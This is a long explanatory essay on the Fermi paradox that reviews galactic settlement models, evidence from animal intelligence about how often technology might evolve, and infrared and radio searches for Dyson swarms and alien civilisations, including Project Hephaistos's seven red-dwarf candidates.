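If P is below the critical value, every wave of settlement eventually stops, leaving a cluster of colonies whose outermost members don't expand. If P is above it, settlement continues without limit but leaves small empty pockets surrounded by colonies that chose not to expand. Close to the critical value, both settled and empty regions can be of any size. Earth might be in an empty region even though some civilisations are still spreading.

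Landis estimated that about five suitable stars lie within 30 light years of the Sun. He also guessed that P is one-third, because he thought it equally likely that humanity would destroy itself, survive without leaving, or expand to the stars. These values put the Galaxy close to the critical point, where the empty regions are largest, but there is little evidence for either. As P rises, empty regions become rare. If settlers have reached all six neighbours of a star, the chance that all six societies stay at home is 9% if P is one-third, 1.6% if it is one-half, and one in a million if it is 0.9.

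The answer also assumes that societies that don't expand at first never do so later. If each had a 1% chance of starting to expand every 10,000 years, about 63% would have done so after a million years. Together with the colonies that expanded from the start, that raises the effective P from one-third to about three-quarters. Landis thought that a civilisation that had gone a million years without expanding would probably have settled into a stable way of life, and that might be true of most of them.

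Landis also left out the motion of the stars. At a typical relative speed of 30 kilometres a second, a star drifts 10 light years in about 100,000 years, so a ring of uninterested neighbours doesn't stay in place.

In other models, the Galaxy also stays partly empty. *Invasion percolation solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* (2018) describes slow, irregular growth that leaves large voids even when a civilisation spans the Galaxy. *Galactic Colonization and Competition in a Young Galactic Disk* (2017) argues that rival colonisers would interfere with each other enough to keep the Galaxy from filling up.

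### Settlements that die and are replaced

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included the motion of stars in their model and found that it helps settlement spread. Even if ships were too slow or had too short a range to keep the frontier moving, the fastest stars would carry settlers across the Galaxy within about 300 million years. Settlement fronts therefore do not stall permanently, whereas in Landis's model they do.

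What can leave Earth empty in this model is the death of settlements. Only some systems are suitable, a limit the researchers call the Aurora effect, after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel in which colonists reach a world that looks habitable but isn't. Each settlement sends out ships until it dies or permanently loses interest, and others may later resettle its system. In the long run, new settlements balance deaths, which gives

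share of suitable systems settled = 1 − (time between launches / settlement lifetime)

The chance that an empty system stays empty for a time t is

exp(−t × share settled / time between launches)

If ships travel up to 10 light years at 1% of light speed and 3% of systems are suitable, only about a quarter of settlements have a suitable system within range. The others must wait an average of about 460,000 years for the stars' motion to bring one close enough, so the average time between launches across all settlements is about 350,000 years. If settlements last a million years, 65% of suitable systems are occupied, and the formula gives Earth about a 15% chance of going unvisited for a million years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues estimate about 10%.

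The result is very sensitive to how far ships can travel. With the same 3% of systems suitable, the formulas give these chances that Earth goes unvisited for a million years:

| Ship range | Settlements last 400,000 years | 1 million years | 3 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 light years | All settlements die out | All settlements die out | 80% |
| 10 light years | 68% | 15% | 8% |
| 20 light years | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |

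With a range of 20 light years, most settlements always have a target within reach, and the Galaxy stays nearly full. With a range of 5 light years, settlements usually die before they can found another. A range between these two can leave the Galaxy inhabited but Earth unvisited.

Computer simulations with 10,000 systems widened that middle ground. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years but launched only once every 210,000 years on average, so the formula predicted that all of them would die out. Small clusters survived because suitable systems happened to lie close together and could keep resettling one another. A system chosen at random had about an 89% chance of going a million years without a settlement.

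A million years is a short time for this question. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues chose it because it was the longest period their simulations covered, and they note that the chance of going unvisited falls over longer periods. If that chance is 15% for each million years, it is about one in 150 million for 10 million years. If it is 89% for each million years, it is 31% for 10 million years and one in 115,000 for 100 million. The model therefore probably requires settlers to have come to Earth long ago and vanished. They argue that a settlement that lasted 10,000 years and ended 4 billion years ago would leave no trace. A settlement that lasted a million years would be much harder to miss, because tens of metres of sediment build up on the deep sea floor in that time.

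The model also gives every settlement the same ships for ever, but Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues expect real settlements to differ, with the fastest expanders dominating. If a few doubled their range from 10 to 20 light years, their descendants would fill the gaps. The model has to explain why we haven't detected any settlements, as well as why none has visited Earth. In the example with million-year settlements, about 2% of all stars are settled, or roughly 190 within 100 light years of the Sun. These settlements would have to use little power, or their waste heat would be conspicuous.

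The energy needed for interstellar travel could still keep most civilisations at home. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite Stephen Ashworth's estimate that a ship carrying 10,000 people at 5% of light speed would need about 6,900 zettajoules (a zettajoule is 10^21 joules). That is six years of the entire energy output of a society of 900 billion people spread across its planetary system. A Type II civilisation, however, would collect as much energy in about a sixtieth of a second.

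### Machines that spread quietly

Ivliev proposes sending probes instead of people. The decisive threshold, in his view, is "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", meaning AI-run industry in space that can build, repair and extend itself without supplies from the home planet. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from it. A civilisation past the threshold could send 10-kilogram probes at 1% of light speed, each needing about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a large power station generates in half a day. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would reach every star within about 100 light years. If each probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

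Such a network would be hard to see because its probes would stay dormant for long periods, signal rarely and copy themselves only within set limits. Ivliev argues that some civilisations would build one even if they didn't want an empire, because copies of their knowledge and genomes around other stars would protect against a disaster at home. He writes the condition as pV > c, where p is the chance of such a disaster, V the value of what the copies would save, and c their cost. The astronomer Sergey Popov had suggested that AI advisers would dissuade civilisations from expanding for prestige. Ivliev replies that backups serve a different purpose, and that only one civilisation would need to recognise their value.

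Ivliev argues that even quiet probes should have reached the Solar System by now, so he thinks old, stable civilisations probably never passed the threshold of autonomous industry in space anywhere within reach of us. His argument therefore supports early death or rare intelligence rather than a Galaxy full of quiet probes.

The weak point in Ivliev's argument is his evidence that no probes are here. Haqq-Misra and Baum note that probes 1 to 10 metres across could be in the asteroid belt or other stable orbits unnoticed. Ivliev's probes would be smaller and mostly inactive, and he concedes that searches for such objects remain underdeveloped. Until astronomers have examined those places closely, the absence of known probes is much better evidence against large, active machines than against small, inactive ones.

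## What animal brains show about repeated intelligence

Explanations of the Fermi paradox in which civilisations die young, stay at home or go unseen assume that civilisations arise fairly often. Nobody can check this on other planets, but Earth's other animals offer a partial test. If evolution tends to repeat high intelligence, some of our distant relatives should have evolved something similar independently, whereas they should show little of it if it is a fluke of one lineage.

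### Measuring a brain

Large animals have large brains whatever they do with them, so the psychologist Harry Jerison proposed in 1973 to compare a brain with the size expected for the animal's body. His encephalisation quotient (EQ), with masses in grams, is

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

An average mammal has an encephalisation quotient (EQ) of 1, and a human has one of about 7. The measure is crude, since a person who goes from 65 to 85 kilograms loses about a sixth of their EQ without becoming less intelligent. EQ also ignores which part of the brain is large, a weakness that *Cranial anatomy, palaeoneurology, palaeobiology and stratigraphic age of the large-bodied ornithopod, Muttaburrasaurus* raises for plant-eating dinosaurs.

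Counting neurons is more direct. Researchers dissolve a brain into a soup of cell nuclei and count those that came from neurons. The brains of a goldcrest (a tiny songbird), a short-tailed shrew and a painted turtle all weigh about 0.37 grams, but the goldcrest's has 164 million neurons, the shrew's 59 million and the turtle's 14 million, according to figures collected in *How smart was T. rex?* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2024).

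But neuron counts predict behaviour poorly across distantly related groups. Giraffes have about 1.7 billion neurons in the forebrain, more than capuchin monkeys, which are skilled with tools. Crows have 6 to 17 times as many neurons as pigeons in the part of the brain that handles complex thought, but pigeons match them in some tests of number and short-term memory. Many neurons run the body. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) calculate that body mass accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals.

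Usually only the skull of an extinct animal survives, so palaeontologists make a cast of the space that held the brain. In birds and mammals the brain nearly fills that space. In large adult alligators it fills only 31% to 42%, so an estimate of a dinosaur's brain size from a cast can be two or three times too large. Palaeontologists also can't tell from a cast how densely the neurons were packed.

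### The dinosauroid

In the early 1980s the Canadian palaeontologist Dale Russell asked what dinosaurs might have become if they had not died out. He started from *Stenonychosaurus*, a small two-legged theropod with a large brain for a dinosaur, forward-facing eyes and grasping hands. Theropods are the mostly meat-eating group that includes *Tyrannosaurus* and birds. Russell and the model-maker Ron Séguin built a life-size sculpture of an imagined descendant of *Stenonychosaurus*, the "dinosauroid", which stood upright, had no tail and looked much like a green, scaly person.

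Naish and Tattersdill (2021), in *Art, anatomy, and the stars*, found from Russell's letters that he had corresponded with Carl Sagan and taken part in the SETI programme. Russell thought the human form might be "a target that is easy for natural selection to hit". He reasoned that a heavy head balances best on a short, vertical neck, which favours an upright body, and that upright animals throw and use tools more efficiently.

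However, Russell and Séguin assumed the dinosauroid's brain size. They gave it a braincase of 1,100 millilitres to match a small woman's skull, which produced an EQ of 7.1. Caspar and colleagues estimate that *Stenonychosaurus* had a 39-gram brain in a 47-kilogram body, for an EQ of about 0.25. That is high for a dinosaur, but a quarter of the average for a mammal. The lineage's EQ would have had to rise nearly thirtyfold, and the exercise doesn't show that it would have.

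Critics objected mostly to the model's human shape. Birds and other theropods carry their bodies horizontally, and a brainier one might have kept doing so. John McLoughlin's intelligent theropod of 1984 had a long tail and no human features. Later skeletons also showed that hands of this type could not move a finger like a thumb, as Russell's model assumed. Palaeontologist Darren Naish argues on his TetZoo blog, in *dinosauroid at nearly 40 years old*, that we should not expect the animal's descendants to be humanoid. This is a good objection to the sculpture, but it leaves open whether a feathered, long-tailed toolmaker could have evolved.

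### The tyrannosaur's neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel made a much bolder claim about real dinosaurs in *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons* (2022; journal version 2023). She compared the brain and body sizes of dinosaurs with those of living birds and reptiles. Theropod brains seemed to scale with body size as birds' brains do, so she assumed they had bird-like neuron densities. On that assumption, *Tyrannosaurus* would have had as many forebrain neurons as a baboon, and she suggested that such animals might have made tools and had culture.

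Caspar and colleagues disputed both steps. The figure of 3.3 billion assumed that the brain filled the whole cavity, but they used 31% to 42%, the range in alligators. They also used one method to estimate every body mass and did not treat related species as independent data points. By their estimates, *Tyrannosaurus* had a brain no larger for its body than a living reptile's. Only the more bird-like theropods, including *Stenonychosaurus*, matched birds.

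| *Tyrannosaurus* | Brain mass | Forebrain neurons at reptile density | At bird density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herculano-Houzel | 202–343 g | 320–450 million | 2.2–3.3 billion |
| Caspar and colleagues | 97–174 g | 245–360 million | 1–2 billion |

For comparison, crows and their relatives have 0.4 to 1.2 billion neurons and macaques have 0.8 to 1.7 billion. The estimate depends far more on the assumed neuron density than on the assumed brain size, and fossils don't preserve neuron density. *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data* later re-estimated the count using the animal's place on the family tree and reptile-like scaling, and got 378 million neurons, with a 95% range from about 100 million to 1.3 billion.

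Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like*, criticised both sides for oversimplifying and for neglecting what cognition is for. They argued that warm-blooded animals, which must find a lot of food, should evolve better brains for exploring. Caspar and colleagues replied that the fossil record doesn't support this. Ceratosaurs, a theropod group, were probably warm-blooded for some 150 million years but kept small, primitive brains until they died out. Brains grew markedly only in the line leading to mammals, in the theropod group that includes birds, and probably in pterosaurs. Caspar and colleagues also withdrew one of their own arguments, that some whales have more cortical neurons than humans without being cleverer. A new count from a minke whale suggests that the old whale figures were far too high.

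Both teams agree that neuron estimates for dinosaurs are too vague to show how clever the animals were. The estimates therefore don't support the idea that large dinosaurs came close to technology, but they don't show that the animals were stupid either. Living reptiles do better in tests than their reputation suggests.

### Problem-solvers on separate branches

Living animals are better evidence because people can test them. Our line split from that of reptiles and birds about 320 million years ago. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, which uses neuron counts from 251 species, reports that birds and mammals have since evolved larger brains separately. Bird brains are about six times the size expected for a reptile of the same body weight, and mammal brains about eight times. The brains of parrots and songbirds, including crows, have about twice as many neurons as primate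 brains of the same mass (*Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*).

In 2002 researchers at Oxford gave Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, a straight wire and a tube with a small bucket of food at the bottom. In nine of ten valid trials, she bent the wire into a hook and pulled the bucket up. Wild-caught crows of her species turned out to bend their stick tools too, so Betty may have been using a habit rather than working out a solution.

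Planning is harder to show. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to open a box with a particular tool, then took the box away. When the birds were offered the tool among useless objects, they usually picked it and kept it until the box came back, 15 minutes later in one test and 17 hours later in another. Bonobos and orangutans had saved tools for up to 14 hours in a 2006 experiment by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call. Critics of the raven study replied that training had already linked the tool with food, so the birds might have chosen it without thinking about the future.

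Figaro, a captive Goffin's cockatoo, bit long splinters off a wooden beam and used them to rake in nuts. Caspar and colleagues note that Goffin's cockatoo is the only parrot species known for sophisticated tool use in the wild, and that only two species in the crow family make tools in the wild. All three live on remote islands. Tool use in a strict sense occurs in 9 genera of birds and 20 of primates, but more species seem to be able to use tools than need to.

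The lineages of elephants, dolphins and primates split roughly 90 to 100 million years ago, when mammals had much smaller brains. In 2011 Joshua Plotnik and colleagues had pairs of Asian elephants pull in a table of food with a single rope threaded round it. The rope slid out if one elephant pulled alone, and the elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner. Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, wear sponges on their beaks while they search the sea floor, and calves learn this from their mothers. Whales and elephants have about 6 to 11 billion neurons in the cortex, compared with 12 to 16 billion in humans, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

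The octopus is the case most distantly related to us. Our lineages split more than 550 million years ago, and the common ancestor was probably a worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto let untrained octopuses watch trained ones attack either a red or a white ball. Afterwards, the watchers mostly attacked the same colour. Divers in Indonesia later filmed octopuses carrying coconut shell halves across the sea floor and assembling them into a shelter.

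Each experiment could have a simpler explanation, and few animals have been tested in laboratories. Still, it would be hard to explain away all of the experiments. Flexible problem-solving has evolved independently in at least three groups: birds, mammals and octopuses. The usual argument that dinosaurs went a long time without evolving intelligence also overlooks crows and parrots, which are dinosaurs.

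### What one lineage has built

None of these animals has built an industry. The difference seems to be that humans have cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it learned from the last, so people develop techniques that nobody could invent alone.

In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested for the beginnings of cumulative culture with a puzzle box that had three stages, each building on the previous one and giving a better reward. In five of eight groups of nursery-school children, at least two children reached the last stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it, after each group had spent 30 hours with the box, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. The children showed one another what to do, copied one another's actions and shared their rewards, which the chimpanzees and capuchins rarely did.

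Chimpanzees split from us only 6 or 7 million years ago, so whatever they lack that we have can't be something large-brained apes get automatically. It may come in degrees, though. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that bumblebees with no trained bee to learn from never opened a certain two-step box in up to 24 days, but some learned to do it from a trained bee. An insect can therefore learn from others something it is unlikely to discover alone. But nobody has seen an animal tradition that keeps growing more complex, or an animal language that combines signals into an open-ended range of new messages.

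An intelligent animal's body and habitat can also keep it from developing technology. An octopus lives a year or two, and its mother dies at about the time it hatches, so she can't teach it anything. Dolphins live long and learn from their mothers, but they have no hands and can't light a fire underwater. Crows have only a beak and feet for handling objects. A technological species probably needs a good brain, something like hands, a long childhood among others and life on dry land. Each of these has evolved many times on Earth, but they have very rarely occurred together.

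Once people had language and cumulative culture, the later steps happened more than once. Farming began independently in several parts of the world. People in the Andes learned to smelt copper without contact with Eurasia, so metalworking is unlikely to have been a rare accident. Fire is a less clear case. Our extinct relatives also used it, but they had probably inherited much of their toolmaking from ancestors we share. The more doubtful step is the earlier one, from a clever animal to one whose knowledge accumulates.

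### Would it happen again?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that human-like intelligence would not evolve again if the history of life were replayed. He drew on the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit about 508 million years old that is full of strange animals, most of which he thought had left no descendants. He believed nobody could have predicted which would survive. One inconspicuous animal, *Pikaia*, seemed to be an early relative of the vertebrates, and Gould suggested that if it had died out, vertebrates, including humans, might never have existed. He accepted that natural laws set broad limits on what can evolve, but thought that the details, including whether self-conscious intelligence appears, depend on accident.

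Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, drew the opposite lesson in *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003). Sabre teeth evolved in both placental mammals and relatives of marsupials, and camera-like eyes in both octopuses and vertebrates. He concluded that few designs work well and that evolution repeatedly produces them, including large brains and something close to human minds. He thought that humans were nearly bound to appear once life got started, but that planets where it starts may be very rare, so his argument does little to settle the Fermi paradox.

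Gould's lottery argument is weaker for intelligence than for vertebrates, because octopuses show that a clever animal need not have a backbone. Conway Morris's case is weakest on technology, the trait that matters here, because he can list many examples of eyes and several of cleverness but only one of technology. Lineweaver's objection from shared ancestry also weakens his list, because crows, apes and dolphins all evolved their intelligence from a forebrain they inherited from an early vertebrate. Even the octopus shares some of the genes that lay out our nervous system.

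The philosopher Russell Powell, in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), takes that objection seriously but still defends part of the case for repetition. He asks how much of the machinery behind a trait was already shared by two lineages before each evolved it. On that test, he argues, brains that combine the senses into a picture of their surroundings evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods such as insects, and in octopuses and their relatives. He thinks such minds may well be common wherever complex animals live. He doesn't extend this to cumulative technology, which has no comparable record of repetition.

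The evidence fits Powell's division best, but it doesn't show that the last link is extremely hard. Count great apes other than humans, elephants, dolphins, crows, parrots and octopuses as six trials that have so far failed to produce technology. The zero-count bound allows each a chance of up to 39%. If a planet typically produces seven such lineages, the chance that at least one becomes technological is

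| Chance for each clever lineage | Chance that at least one of seven succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |

We can't distinguish between these rows from six failures. The trials are also unfinished because all six lineages are still alive, though humans may have prevented them from succeeding by arriving first. This link is a plausible reason why technology might be rare, but we have no measurement of how rare it is.

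In Ivory Coast, researchers dug up stones that chimpanzees used to crack nuts about 4,300 years ago, and chimpanzees there still crack nuts in much the same way. A site where another animal's tools had grown steadily more elaborate over the centuries would show that cumulative culture had begun twice, and would make it look much easier to evolve. If biologists instead decoded an open-ended language in whales, the main obstacle to technology would no longer be language, but the need for hands, fire and dry land.

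## What searches for type II civilisations have found

Evidence from animals does not settle how often evolution produces a technological species, but astronomers can look for what such a species might build. Finding nothing is informative only if they would probably have noticed it, and Crawford thinks most kinds of search are still far from that point. Waste heat is the best test for Type II civilisations because any civilisation that uses starlight must give it off, and infrared satellites have mapped the whole sky.

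### How astronomers look for a swarm

A swarm that intercepts a share γ of its star's light, the covered fraction, changes what a telescope receives in two ways:

remaining starlight = (1 − γ) × the star's output

waste heat = γ × the star's output

If a swarm at 300 K, about room temperature, covered 10% of a star like the Sun, the star would look 10% fainter in visible light, which is easy to miss. At a wavelength of 12 microns, where the star emits little, it would look about 60 times brighter. Even a swarm covering 1% of the star would make it about seven times brighter at that wavelength.

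Astronomers identify a star's type from its distance and its visible and near-infrared brightness, then use ordinary stars of that type to predict how much mid-infrared light it should emit. If it emits more, they fit a model of a Dyson swarm to the excess. The model has two adjustable numbers, the swarm's temperature and the fraction of the star it covers. Cooler objects emit a larger share of their heat at longer wavelengths, so the ratio of the excess at two wavelengths gives the temperature, and the total excess gives the fraction covered. Most searches measure the excess at only two wavelengths, so the model can match almost any smooth excess, and a good fit shows little more than that an excess exists.

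Natural objects produce the same infrared excess. Young stars often have a disc of gas and dust around them, but they also tend to flicker, sit in glowing clouds and emit a particular red light from hydrogen. Older stars can have debris discs, made of dust from colliding asteroids or planets. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) note in *Project Hephaistos* that their formula for a swarm is identical to the formula for a thin disc of warm dust. They cite an estimate that about one old star in 10,000 has bright, warm dust. If that rate held across a sample of 5 million stars, about 500 would show a natural excess. A distant galaxy behind the star can also add infrared light.

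An excess can therefore only identify stars worth studying. Wright quotes Dyson's 1966 rule that nobody should call an object artificial unless it "appears pathological in at least two independent modes of observation".

Searches became practical in the 1980s with the Infrared Astronomical Satellite (IRAS). Using its data, Jugaku and Nishimura found no good candidates among 384 nearby Sun-like stars, which puts an upper limit of about 0.8% on the share of such stars with swarms. In 2009 Richard Carrigan looked for stars completely hidden by swarms and found four good candidates, all probably distant red giants.

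### Seven red dwarfs

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, combines data from three surveys. The Gaia satellite gives distances and visible brightness, the 2MASS survey measures near-infrared light, and the WISE satellite measures light at 12 and 22 microns.

The project's first paper, *Project Hephaistos I* (2022), used the share of stars with an infrared excess to set upper limits on the share that could have a swarm. It covered more than 100 million stars, out to about 16,000 light years. In the most favourable case, the limit was about one star in 100,000, which would still allow a million swarms in the Galaxy. The limit is weak because the project had not yet tried to distinguish swarms from dusty stars and overlapping sources. If none of the 100 million stars had shown an excess, the limit could have been as low as 3 in 100 million.

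In their 2024 search, Suazo and colleagues examined about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light years) one by one. They used measurements of 265 ordinary stars to build 220,745 models of how those stars would look if swarms at 100 to 700 K covered at least 10% of each star. They then compared the 5 million stars with the models and removed likely natural cases.

| Stage of the 2024 search | Stars left |
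|---|---|
| Stars within 300 parsecs in all three surveys | about 5 million |
| WISE detects the star at 12 and 22 microns | about 320,000 |
| Brightness matches a swarm model to within about 20% | 11,243 |
| Image-recognition software finds no surrounding cloud | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, a companion star or an extended shape | 5,137 |
| Clear signal at both wavelengths | 368 |
| Inspection by eye | 7 |

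Suazo and colleagues inspected 368 stars by eye and found that 328 overlapped with another source. The seven final candidates, labelled A to G, are all red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. In the fitted models, the swarms would have temperatures of 100 to 275 K and block 3% to 16% of the starlight. The researchers said it was premature to assume that swarms caused the excess infrared light.

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, later studied the seven candidates and three similar stars, H, I and J, and found that all ten had the masses, sizes and surface gravity of ordinary mature red dwarfs. Spectra of some of them showed no sign of youth, which made a disc left over from the star's formation unlikely. A debris disc also fit poorly, because ordinary ones are colder and re-emit less than 1% of the starlight. Astronomers know of a few exceptionally bright discs around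 red dwarfs, but those stars emit the hydrogen light that the candidates mostly lack.

### Galaxies behind the stars

The best explanation is that the infrared light came from somewhere else. WISE blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 microns and 12 arcseconds at 22 microns (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). It therefore records a star and a dusty galaxy almost directly behind it as one source.

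In 2024 Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely produce steady radio emission that telescopes can detect, whereas galaxies with an active black hole often do. Sharper radio images later showed that the source near G is such a galaxy and appears more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

*Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, July 2026) reports James Webb Space Telescope observations of D and E made in 2025. A swarm with the properties fitted to either star would be too close to it for Webb to separate the two, but the images show a second object about one arcsecond from each star. Spectra place both objects, which are galaxies, billions of light years away. Each star supplies about 80% of the combined light at 5.6 microns, but at 15 microns D supplies about 2% and E about 10%, and the galaxies supply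 the rest. Neither star shows a clear infrared excess of its own. The galaxy behind D probably contains a feeding black hole wrapped in hot dust, and the one behind E seems to be forming stars rapidly.

In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) used existing images to check the other candidates. They measured whether the infrared light was centred on the star or to one side of it, and looked for faint galaxies where the light was centred.

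| Candidate | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A | A radio source about 1.3 arcseconds away suggests a galaxy; Webb is due to check |
| B | Strong: the radio source and the 12-micron light share a position about 3 arcseconds from the star |
| C | Strong: a probable galaxy lies 3.5 arcseconds from the star and 0.4 from the centre of the 12-micron light |
| D and E | Webb found a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each |
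| F | No galaxy found, and Webb's programme doesn't include it |
| G | Radio telescopes confirmed a galaxy |

H and J have possible contaminants nearby, and I has none that anyone has found. These three have weaker signals than the original seven.

The position of the infrared light is not conclusive by itself. Ren and colleagues ran the same test on 155 ordinary red dwarfs and found that weak signals often appear a few arcseconds from the star. Candidate C's offset could be due to chance, so the case against it depends on the galaxy at that position.

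Candidate F is the only one of the seven without a known or suspected contaminant, but this is weak evidence that it is unusual. The same archival checks found no convincing contaminant for D or E, yet Webb found a galaxy behind each. The lack of a radio source at F does little to rule out a background galaxy, since Ren and colleagues found radio emission from only 12 of 144 known hot, dusty galaxies.

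Suazo and colleagues had expected only about two of their stars to have a misleading galaxy behind them. They estimated from the density of infrared galaxies on the sky that about one star in 90,000 has one close enough to mislead, and multiplied this rate by the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected clearly at both wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars were detected clearly only because a galaxy had made them look bright, so the rate should apply to all 5 million stars, which gives about 60 alignments. That figure is too high, because it includes galaxies that other stages of the search would have caught.

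If very red galaxies explain all seven candidates, there must be about one for every two square degrees of sky. Astronomers have counted about one per 30 square degrees among brighter ones. Fainter galaxies are perhaps ten times as numerous at the typical difference in brightness, so chance alignments could plausibly account for most or all of the candidates. Mid-infrared telescopes proposed for the 2030s would take sharper images of wide areas and should produce fewer false alarms.

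### Whole galaxies

A civilisation that spread through its galaxy and enclosed most of the stars would make the whole galaxy glow in the infrared. In 2015, Griffith and colleagues in the Ĝ ("G-hat") project looked for this glow in about 100,000 extended sources in the WISE catalogue. They found some unusually bright galaxies but no good candidate for a galaxy-wide civilisation. Infrared colours alone can't separate waste heat from dust, bursts of star formation or active black holes, so the survey could set limits only on civilisations that used more than about 50% to 80% of their galaxy's starlight. If the survey would have recognised every such case, at most about 3 in 100,000 galaxies contain such a civilisation.

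Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, used a more sensitive method on 129 nearby galaxies. They fitted each galaxy's light in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to mid-infrared, with a model of its stars, dust and black hole, then checked whether adding swarms to the model improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. To test the method, they added simulated waste heat from 300 K swarms to the measurements. They could detect the simulated swarms in half the elliptical galaxies, which have little dust, once the swarms used 4% to 5% of the starlight. In spiral galaxies like ours, the swarms had to use about 20%.

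None of the 129 galaxies needed swarms to explain its light. The method would have detected swarms using 25% of the starlight in 112 of them, so the upper limit on the share of galaxies with such swarms is about 3/112, or 2.6%. It would have detected swarms using 5% of the starlight in only 19 galaxies, so that limit is 14.6%.

Active black holes remain the hardest objects to tell from swarms. In M77, a nearby spiral galaxy with a black hole hidden in dust, the model fitted a swarm blocking 18% of the starlight, but the evidence was too weak for a detection. When Curtis and colleagues removed the galaxy's centre, the figure fell to 10%, with a large uncertainty, and they attribute what remained to stray light from the centre. Waste heat from a real civilisation should be distributed like the stars across the whole disc. A spectrum could also help to distinguish dust from a swarm, because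 dust reddens the light that passes through it and a swarm need not.

Other searches have larger samples but narrower aims. In 2016 Brian Lacki looked for galaxies completely enclosed by a very cold artificial screen and found none among roughly 3 million. Huang and colleagues (2026) set upper limits on waste heat of between 1.7% and 2.9% of starlight in about 20,000 galaxies. Curtis and colleagues object that these are average limits calculated using the Milky Way's brightness. The sample also excluded galaxies with the infrared colours of active black holes or starbursts, so the search may have missed a civilisation in one of them.

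Galaxy searches provide almost no evidence about scattered Type II civilisations. In the 29 quietest galaxies of the newest search, the typical upper limit on captured starlight is 0.3%. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that is the output of 300 million average stars. A civilisation might also prefer small stars, which are far more numerous and last far longer than bright ones but produce little of a galaxy's light. It could enclose many of them without being noticeable from another galaxy.

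### Radio silence

Radio searches test a different claim, that somebody is transmitting. The best-known candidate, the "Wow" signal picked up by a telescope in Ohio in 1977, has never recurred. According to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), it may have come from a cloud of hydrogen that brightened suddenly when a stellar flare hit it. Other searches have reported candidate signals, but nobody has confirmed any of them.

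Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar estimated in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (2018) how much of the possible range of radio signals the large searches had examined. They described that range using eight dimensions, including a transmitter's position, frequency, bandwidth and strength, and how often its signal repeats. The searches had covered about 6 parts in a billion billion of it, which is roughly the volume of a large hot tub compared with that of the Earth's oceans. Even a thousandfold increase since then would leave the total below one part in 100 trillion.

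That fraction depends on how wide a range of signals the researchers chose to consider, so it is not the chance of noticing a given civilisation. A powerful beacon that was always on would be much easier to find than a faint one that repeated once a year. But the fraction shows that we can't infer much from radio silence about how many civilisations exist.

### What a count of zero allows

Infrared searches give a more useful limit because their sample is better defined. If none of the 5 million stars in the 2024 search has a swarm, and the search would have recognised any that did, the zero-count bound is 3 divided by 5 million, or 6 stars in 10 million. At most about 60,000 stars would then have swarms in a galaxy of 100 billion.

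The search would not have recognised every swarm. WISE detected only about 320,000 of the stars at both 12 and 22 microns. A large swarm would make its star brighter at those wavelengths, but many red dwarfs are so faint that WISE might still not detect them. The search also rejected any star whose 22-micron signal was below 3.5 times the noise, which is why it dropped H, I and J. Six of the seven candidates had signals between 3.5 and 5 times the noise, so the search would have missed all six if they had been half as bright. Faintness is much less of a problem for stars like the Sun, which are at least 30 times as luminous as D and E.

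Other cuts could have removed real swarms. Suazo and colleagues excluded variable stars to avoid young ones, but a swarm with very large collectors would also make its star's brightness vary. They excluded stars whose images overlapped with another source, which could remove a star with a swarm if a galaxy lay behind it. A nearly complete swarm might hide its star from Gaia, and a swarm colder than 100 K would emit mostly at wavelengths too long for WISE.

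Nobody has measured how many real swarms these cuts would remove. The last row of the table shows how the limit would change if they removed nine in ten.

| Assumption about the 2024 search | Stars effectively searched | Largest share with swarms | Swarms in the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would have recognised every swarm | 5 million | 6 in 10 million | 60,000 |
| It could recognise swarms only around stars that WISE detected | 320,000 | 9 in a million | 940,000 |
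| Later cuts also removed nine in ten of those | 32,000 | 9 in 100,000 | 9.4 million |

The count of zero also depends on the unresolved candidates being natural. If F turned out to be a swarm, the limit in the first row would rise to about 95,000. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* mentions 54 more candidates from a separate 2024 infrared search by Contardo and Hogg, and any swarm among them would also change the count.

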